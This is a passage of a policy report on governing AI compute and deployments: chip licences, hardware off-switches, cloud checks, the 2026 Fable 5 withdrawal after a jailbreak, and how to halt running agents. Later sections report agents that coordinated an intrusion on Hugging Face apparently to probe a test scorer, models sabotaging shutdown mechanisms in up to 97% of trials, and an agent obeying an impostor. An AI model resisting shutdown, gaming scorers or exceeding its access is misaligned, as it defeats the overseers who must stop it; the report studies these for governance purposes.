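When 30-day licences are no longer renewed, a third of the chips stop within 10 days and all of them within 30. The average chip has 15 days left, so a site with 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed could still perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold for a training run. A site with 100,000 chips could perform five times the threshold. Three-day licences would reduce these amounts by 90%.

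Shorter licences also make an accidental outage at the issuer more damaging, because the same formula applies. A two-day outage would stop 7% of chips with 30-day licences and two thirds of chips with three-day licences. Owners could protect themselves by renewing early. If every chip renewed halfway through its 30 days, an outage of up to 15 days would stop no chips. A deliberate refusal to renew would also stop none for the first 15 days, because in both cases the chips simply receive no new licence. Petrie suggests making licences last long enough, for example several days, for communication to be restored by other means, such as satellite links or couriers.

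Licences are therefore better suited to preventing long-term use of stolen or smuggled chips than to emergencies in which hours matter. In an emergency, a command to a cooperative data centre would be faster, and licences would eventually stop the chips the command did not reach.

### Where the controls would sit

An attacker could target a single licence check on a chip, so Petrie proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" on each chip. Each block checks its own licences and controls a simple but essential piece of circuitry, such as a switch that sends data left or right. Because a fault in any part of the chip spoils the overall computation, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them.

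Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Petrie would also mix several types of block, some with different cryptography and some with none, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock the whole chip. The design controls only whether a chip may run, whatever the workload, although Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models.

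In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a more adaptable system. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second, secure processor. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through the secure processor, which could block or encrypt it. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase its secrets and blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

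The rules would be in the secure processor's firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, so the parties to an agreement could change them. The rules could limit the total FLOP of a training run, require a licence for computations above a certain size, or require a model's weights to be encrypted so that they work only on other chips of this kind. A chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working, so each update would act as a temporary licence.

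In 2024 the team was building a demonstration unit from ordinary components for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. The team did not intend the unit to meet the full security requirements. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency later commissioned a three-part study, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the first part. One open engineering question is how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow the chip down.

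### Limiting totals, connections and speed

H100 chips already have counters for their operations, and a licence could set a maximum. But a cap low enough to prevent a large training run would also stop chips doing ordinary work. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips takes only 10^21 from each, which an H100 performs in 29 days of answering customers' questions. To distinguish the two, the chips would have to keep a joint total for each job, which is one reason the flexible design puts a processor between the chip and the network.

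Another option is to build limits on communication into the chips. BIS once asked for comments on a proposal to keep traffic below 1 gigabyte a second outside an authorised group of chips. The limit may be too generous, since a link of that speed could carry an update to every weight in a 300-billion-weight model in 10 minutes.

The limit would still cripple ordinary training, which exchanges such changes about once a second. But the computers that trained INTELLECT-1 across several continents needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. Models trained this way had reached about 10 billion weights, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to the best models. If it can, a limit would have to be far stricter to work, and would interfere with more legitimate scientific computing.

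Slowing a chip may also be better than stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026) argue in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that a full shutdown halts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. In their simulation of an Nvidia A100, cutting the capacity of one shared on-chip memory to an eighth slowed the reading of prompts by up to 80% but hardly affected the writing of answers. Making the same memory respond eight times more slowly had the opposite effect, cutting the speed of writing answers by 80%. The added circuits are tiny, and the chip settles at its new speed in well under a millisecond.

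Throttling is useful when nobody is sure that an AI system is dangerous, because it gives investigators time while other work continues. It is a weak defence against an owner with spare chips, who could make up for an 80% cut by using five times as many. Ma and Forzani also assume that an attacker cannot alter the chip itself.

### What engineers could build, and when

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed the published work on 20 mechanisms. They include administrative measures such as export controls as well as functions built into chips.

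| Class | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | 8 | Export controls; inspections; cloud companies refusing customers |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | 7 | Software location checks; chip registers |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | 8 | Operation counters secure enough for regulators; off-switches; flexible guarantees |
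| Speculative | No clear way to build it | 3 | Training that needs several parties' signatures; connection limits inside chips |

The numbers add up to 26 because six mechanisms have versions in two classes. The mechanisms in the top class all rely on records, inspections or legal powers, and none of them makes a chip enforce a rule. Off-switches are two classes lower because nobody has manufactured one and tested it against physical attacks. Remote disablement is classed both as a research problem and as speculative, the latter because Ansari expects many states to reject another country's control over their chips. The ratings are one author's reading of public sources, and secret work may be further ahead.

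Firmware changes could arrive much sooner than new chips. An H100 already has keys fused into it and checks its firmware's signature at startup. Petrie's earlier licensing design used this kind of security hardware, and Petrie still considers it the fastest route. However, the existing protections isolate customers who share a cloud computer from one another and don't defend the chip against its owner. Firmware may be good enough for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement between rivals.

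Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari thinks that sometime between 2032 and 2036, chip manufacturing might become too dispersed for governments to impose such designs, so even a prompt start might be too late.

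Older chips, which have no off-switch, would remain a problem after that. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. At that rate, the total would grow about 28-fold in four years, and chips made before the change would provide less than 4% of it. But those older chips would still have as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips had at the start of the four years, and a determined group could collect some of them.

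### Attacks on the chip and on the keys

A chip licence has to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, whereas most computer security keeps strangers away from a machine. The owner can take the chip to a laboratory and try again if an attack fails. Ansari distinguishes attackers by their resources. Companies trying to avoid a rule would mostly look for software flaws. A well-funded criminal group could disturb the chip's voltage at the right moment to make it skip a check. States could edit circuits with an ion beam or take chips apart to learn how they work.

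Petrie's design makes each of these attacks harder. A voltage attack is unreliable even against one circuit and would have to succeed against thousands. The circuits on advanced chips are too fine for most common ion-beam tools. The main type of block contains only a public key, so an attacker has no secret to steal from it.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against voltage attacks and against power measurements that reveal secret keys. Power measurements pose little threat to a block that holds no secret. Even if protection tripled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5% of the transistors on an H100. Tests on real chips are needed to show how well the blocks would resist a skilled attacker.

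Even a state would struggle to alter tens of thousands of chips one at a time. A more serious threat is that a state could plant a weakness in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip produced. Ansari argues that governments should aim for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear verification, rather than demand perfect protection. Evidence of tampering works as a standard for chips in declared data centres but does little about smuggled chips, because inspectors never see them.

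The issuer's private keys are a more attractive target than any chip, because an attacker can license every chip by stealing them or permanently disable every chip by destroying all the copies. Keeping extra copies protects against destruction but makes the keys easier to steal. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several locations, different keys for different batches of chips, and signatures from several independent parties. Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), list the security of an off-switch as an open research question. They worry about human hackers and about a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with those of its developers) using the switch to shut down other AI systems.

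### The dispute over kill switches

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain possible security risks from "backdoors" (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China. About two weeks earlier, the US government had lifted its block on H20 sales. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's remote shutdown technology was "mature".

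Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). In August it argued more generally, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would destroy trust in American technology. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and points out that its chips also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

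Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government abandoned the programme after a public backlash. Nvidia does accept optional software that the customer controls, such as tools for monitoring a chip's performance.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks differ from the Clipper Chip because they need no new hardware and cannot read data. This defends the Chip Security Act well, since the Act does not require a kill switch. But the Action Fund says it opposes kill switches too, and it does not answer Nvidia's case against chip licences.

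Part of that case applies less strongly to Petrie's design than to the Clipper Chip, whose algorithms were secret. A licence system could be public, and buyers would know about it before they paid. It could also exempt chips for scanners, cars and radar. The objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Thousands of blocks make the lock on each chip more robust, but they all depend on the same issuer, and a mistake by that issuer or a theft from it could affect every licensed chip at once.

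The H20 episode supports Nvidia's commercial argument. China demanded explanations when American lawmakers had only proposed location tracking. China would have a much stronger reason to avoid chips that Washington could switch off, and other buyers might avoid them too. Nvidia has since made location checks compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, but it has not changed its position on remote shutdown. It has also developed Sentry, which Lacsina, in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*, describes as a way to quarantine AI agents within milliseconds. Sentry acts on misbehaving software and is not a licence for the chip.

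### Would shared control answer the objection?

Petrie and colleagues want the flexible system's design to be fully open, so that any government could look for hidden functions. The owner would also review everything the secure processor sent, to prevent secret reports to the manufacturer. Because a factory could depart from the published design, auditors would take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips. That would catch added circuits, though probably not the subtler chemical changes that concern Cankaya. The AI chip beside the secure processor would presumably still be a company's private design, and it could contain a hidden switch.

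Requiring several signatures would make it harder for one government to abuse the system. If a licence needs signatures from k of n parties, a thief has to steal k keys, and n − k + 1 parties can stop a chip by refusing to sign. With five parties and three required signatures, a thief needs three keys to license a chip illegally, and stopping a chip takes three refusals. If all five had to sign, a thief would need all five keys, but any one party could stop everyone's chips.

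It is hard to choose how many signatures to require when the only signatories are two rivals. If the United States and China both had to sign, each could switch off the other's chips by refusing. Fear of retaliation might prevent that, but the country that relied more on the licensed chips would have more to lose. If one signature were enough, each country could license its own chips and neither would be constrained. Adding a third party would allow a rule of two signatures out of three, but the third party would decide every dispute between the two states, so both would have to trust it more than they trust each other.

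Petrie and colleagues also suggest letting owners return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit only on the number of connected chips. A hostile group of signatories could then impose that limit but could not shut down a country's computers. This option is probably the most useful concession to buyers, but it weakens the mechanism in an emergency, because a dangerous model that fits on a small cluster could keep running.

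Ansari says that proposals for shared authority exist only in outline, and rates joint control of training by several signatories as speculative. The proposals do not yet specify who would manage the keys or what should happen if a signatory does not respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a frequent model for such schemes, inspects nuclear sites with their governments' consent and cannot switch any of them off. An agreement on the keys would also have to cover the chips that China makes for itself, which American law cannot require to have an off-switch.

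## Restricting access through cloud providers and model developers

Companies that run AI systems can already refuse people access to those systems, while chips that enforce a licence are still years away. A cloud company can close a customer's account, and a developer that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can refuse a request or block a user or a whole country. Governments can order companies to restrict access in these ways, and in June 2026 the US government did so to remove two leading models from the market within hours.

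How well such orders work depends on what each company can see.

| | Cloud company renting out chips | Developer selling access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Who and where the customer is | Account and payment details, plus any papers it asks for | The same |
| How much computing the customer uses | Yes, from its bills | Yes, from the text processed |
| What the work is | Usually not | Yes, every request and answer |
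| Why the customer wants it | No | Only what the text suggests |
| What happens to the results | No | No |

### Checks on cloud customers

Banks must verify who their customers are before opening an account, and proposals for cloud companies usually copy that duty. The company would check a new customer's identity papers or business registration, find out who owns the business, and compare the names with lists of banned buyers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to run such checks on foreign customers and to report any who trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The reporting plan came from an executive order by President Biden, which set a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*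 (2026).

Cloud companies could report large jobs fairly easily, because their billing records show how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the FLOP used. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for about 289 days at 40% of their peak speed, and no company would overlook a customer of that size. But the customer could save the partly trained weights and move to another provider every 97 days. Three companies would then each see about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and none would have to report it. To detect this, an authority would also need records of smaller jobs and a way to recognise the same customer under different company names.

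A cloud company seldom knows what a job is for. It owns the machines, so it could take the kind of readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to tell training from other work, but it usually promises in its contracts not to look at customers' data. If it rents chips to a reseller, it may not know the final user at all. Closing an account immediately stops the work on that company's machines, but it does not recover weights that the customer has already copied elsewhere, and it may shut down harmless services on the same account.

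BIS classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, so a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip might still rent one in Malaysia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the rules to remote use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover remote use. The Commerce Department then announced its own remote-access rule on 16 November.

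### What a developer can check

A model developer sees much more than a cloud company does, because every request and answer passes through the developer's servers. If it keeps the text, it can search it later for suspicious patterns. Anthropic required customers of its Fable 5 model to accept 30 days of data retention for this purpose. But a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker.

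Country checks rely mainly on the user's internet address and payment card. They stop casual users, but a virtual private network can make a connection appear to come from another country. Nationality is harder to check, since an internet address in Boston does not reveal that the user is French. Even a passport would not be enough under American export rules, which do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign nationals. After the events of June, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality.

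Developers can also release a model in tiers, giving trusted customers abilities that they withhold from everyone else. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend software against attacks.

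The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the conversation and block whatever looks dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Filters this cautious can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. For example, if 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a filter that blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones would stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

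Some users look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a class of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks. It aims to make narrow ones unimportant and universal ones very hard to find.

### The order of 12 June

On Friday, 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. The letter barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, effective immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do so.

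Officials acted after learning of a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. According to Sacks, the government first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

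In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. It called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor, and said that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, the leading developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

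Anthropic's later tests support its technical argument. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, from its smallest family of models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government had disclosed no specific finding to counter it.

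The company nevertheless trained a new classifier in cooperation with the government. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to the law firm Steptoe, the conditions for the return included promises by Anthropic to search its own systems for weaknesses, involve officials in planning later releases, and tell them when it caught people misusing its models.

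No other method of external control has removed a leading model so quickly. Using 30-day chip licences to do the same would have taken up to 30 days. Restoring access to Fable 5 took 19 days, partly because nobody had decided beforehand what Anthropic would have to prove. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI barely address how a system may restart.

The order worked quickly but imprecisely. It was meant for foreigners, but American customers also lost the models, including organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their software. Anyone could still use another company's model to find the flaws in Amazon's report. Rozenshtein notes that some of the researchers needed to fix the problem might be foreign, so the ban on foreign employees could also have hindered the repair.

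The two sides also lacked a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. With a shared scale, officials would have known which tests to ask for before they acted, though they would still have had to decide whether to trust the company's tests.

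### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence for something it exports. Such letters take effect without public consultation, and the department had already used them to block chip sales to China. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the June letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

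Lawyers disagree about what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. The clearest candidate is the weights, because export law covers technology as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. But Fable 5's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only employees who work with them directly. The model's answers are another candidate if they contain information needed to build a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks, but the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

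The remaining case is access to the running model. A user sends a request and receives a reply without seeing the weights or the source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it. The government's best counterargument is probably that a foreign company can distill the model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can laboriously work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, but the deemed export rule still doesn't apply to finished programs.

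Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay describes the directive's legal backing as novel and uncertain. At least one customer sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later, leaving little time for a court to rule. The next developer to receive such a letter will therefore not know whether it has to obey.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

The US government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release. OpenAI showed the model to officials for about a month, then launched a limited preview on 26 June at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reports that the request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. About 20 partners could use the preview, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI had expected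 to stagger the launch but not to face such severe restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model became public on 9 July.

This caused much less disruption than the Fable 5 order because nobody yet depended on the model. It was also more precise, since officials can vet 20 organisations by hand but not hundreds of millions of users. However, some of the people who had to wait would have used GPT-5.6 to defend their systems, and OpenAI gave this as a reason that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its delay as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's withdrawal. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. Google, Microsoft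 and xAI made similar commitments in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

### What the order and the accord leave voluntary

Trump had signed an order on early access to models on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise any requirement for a licence or advance approval.

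The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risks. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly for its biological capabilities might not qualify.

Officials reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

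The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, deals with how the companies supervise themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the other three layers. The companies also agreed to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways and to meet regularly to set standards.

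OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, did not. The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that ignored its auditor would break a public promise but not the law. It leaves open the possibility of later legislation. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

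Some critics argue that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, whatever the order says. Conner makes the case most fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the executive branch now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets early access and when the public can use them. After what happened to Anthropic, developers have good reason to treat a request as mandatory.

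This describes June and July 2026 well. Two of the three leading American developers needed the government's agreement before the public could use their newest models, and one of them had already released its model. Because the framework is secret, it is harder to say how far the system extends beyond those two cases, and harder to detect abuse. Conner points to the administration's separate dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has tried to designate a "supply chain risk", and imagines officials giving a favoured political party early access to a model before an election.

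Conner does not oppose the power and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly objects that the June order followed no formal testing or agreed threshold. A published licensing system would probably have stricter formal rules than the current arrangement, but developers would know them before releasing a model.

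### When the weights are public

All of these controls require users to reach the model through a company. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw the copies, and its filters, account checks and records no longer apply. Users can also usually train away the model's refusals at little cost. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, the Commerce Department's letter three days later would have achieved almost nothing.

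Moonshot publishes the weights of its leading models, and its Kimi K2.7 was among the models that reproduced the findings in the Amazon report. The jailbreak did not unlock the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, so this result does not show that Kimi K2.7 is as capable, but it does show that a model from outside the American government's reach already had the ability that prompted the June order. Restricting a hosted model therefore delays the spread of an ability only until open-weight developers develop it too, and distillation may help them catch up sooner.

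American law offers few ways to stop developers from publishing model weights. Export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put some model weights on the export control list. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Courts might treat weights as speech protected by the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme.

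In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help if they apply at the right points. The most obvious points are before a model is published and in the supply of chips. Cloud companies could also refuse to host a dangerous open model, but they would struggle to notice a customer who installed it privately. A model with 300 billion weights takes up about 600 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which just fits in the combined memory of eight H100 chips. At four bits per weight, it would need only two chips, and a customer renting two chips looks like any other small business to a cloud company.

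## Stopping a model or agent that is already running

Refusing a customer or withdrawing a model prevents new work from starting. Work an agent has already begun is harder to stop, because an agent consists of several parts that often run on different companies' machines. The model only produces text. A separate agent program reads that text and carries out the actions it calls for. If the model writes a request to send an email, no email is sent until the agent program passes the request to an email service, using a password or digital key.

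Perez points out that a model's refusal to shut down is only text, while the agent program is conventional software. Outsiders can therefore stop the program from acting, whatever the model writes, by cancelling its passwords, closing its accounts or cutting its connections. However, one company can rarely do all of this alone.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent. The deployer in the table is the business that uses the agent, for example a shop that buys inventory with it.

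| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | The model produces no further output | The program may still carry out earlier instructions |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The agent loses access to a tool | The program may retry, or use another tool |
| The agent program's server | Deployer or cloud company | The program stops running there | Someone, or an automatic process, can restart it elsewhere |
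| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no requests | The program keeps running, with some actions already under way |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | The operator loses the use of the processors | Existing chips, because export controls cover buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | The machines lose power | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere |

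A provider can block one customer's access to a model without shutting down its servers, which would cut off everyone who uses the model there. Chip licences could make it practical to intervene at the chips, but nobody has built such licences to the necessary standard. An electricity company may not be able to stop a data centre quickly by itself, because data centres have batteries and generators. A sudden power cut can also destroy records that investigators need.

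Several companies may therefore have to act together, but none of the rules that Perez examined requires companies that share a deployment to cooperate in stopping it. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage website names cooperated voluntarily to contain Conficker, a malicious program that spread from November 2008. One participant later said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez wants a plan for stopping the agent, agreed before it starts work, that binds every company whose help would be needed.

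### Halting an agent that places orders

Suppose that a restaurant chain uses an agent to buy supplies. At 9:00 a fault makes it start ordering far too much. It sends one order a minute, at an average of $500, and by 10:00, when a manager notices, it has placed 60 orders worth $30,000. The agent program also has 20 finished orders waiting in a queue. The manager calls one company after another:

1. At 10:00 the model's provider suspends the chain's account. The model writes no new orders, but the program keeps sending the ones in the queue.
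2. At 10:05, after five more orders, the main supplier blocks the agent's login. The program switches to another supplier.
3. At 10:10, after another five, the cloud company shuts down the program's server. The chain had set the program to restart elsewhere after a breakdown, so it resumes at 10:12 from a saved copy of the queue.
4. At 10:15, after three more, the bank freezes the agent's payment card. The last seven orders fail.

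The agent has now placed 73 orders worth $36,500. Retrying and restarting are ordinary features of reliable software, not resistance to being stopped. If the bank had acted first, the total would have stayed at 60 orders, saving $6,500. It is often better to start where the agent's actions take effect, even though stopping the model seems more direct.

Halting the agent does not cancel the 73 orders. The chain has to cancel or return them, recover its money, correct its stock records and delivery calendar, tell suppliers which messages to ignore, and order the food it really needs. To do this, its staff need the list of orders sent, the remaining queue, the agent's memory and activity logs, and a record of which model version it used. They should also note who cut off which access and when, so that they can restore it later.

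Mistakes are easier to undo if actions do not become final immediately. Perez proposes that the law require certain actions to be delayed, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the suppliers had held each order for two hours before shipping it, the chain could still have cancelled all 73 at 10:15. Delaying urgent medical supplies would be harmful, so Perez would allow exceptions and apply the rule only to actions that could do enough harm to justify waiting.

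### Agents that work around restrictions

An agent may also act against attempts to contain it. OpenAI's first account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test. In August, a second OpenAI report and one by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, showed that many agents had worked together and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The outside researchers said the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automated scorer worked.

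Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If Hugging Face's defences had failed, it would not have known which company to ask for help. The incident also showed that Perez's list of six sites omits the channel through which the agents coordinated. Closing that channel might have disrupted the whole group.

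Controlled experiments have produced similar behaviour. Perez cites a study in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the order to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions rather than the user's message. Such experiments use artificial situations, which models often identify as possible tests. In a benchmark with more realistic situations, the rate of resistance was about 16%.

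An agent can also be too obedient. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs proof of the sender's identity and authority. The checks should run outside the agent, so that it cannot disable them or decide for itself whether to obey.

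### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out what stops harmful AI in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the classification rules, then had two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The models read a summary of each incident and up to eight reports about it. Perez settled their disagreements with rules fixed in advance and decided some of the hard cases personally. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

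In 972 of these incidents, or 80%, nothing interrupted the system. If a company withdrew its product after the harm was complete, that did not count as an interruption. The table shows what happened in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
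| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

The technical cut-off, closest to what people imagine as a kill switch, was the rarest kind of stop. Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016 is more typical. The company took Tay offline within a day, after the chatbot began producing racist and antisemitic messages.

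The models also classified the 972 incidents without a stop by whether someone could have intervened. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but Perez classifies 506 as lacking the legal or institutional authority for it and 126 as lacking the technology. One of the 506 involves COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Courts could have stopped using it, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. One of the 126 is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky. The technology needed to intervene did not yet exist.

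The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision.

| Kind of system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

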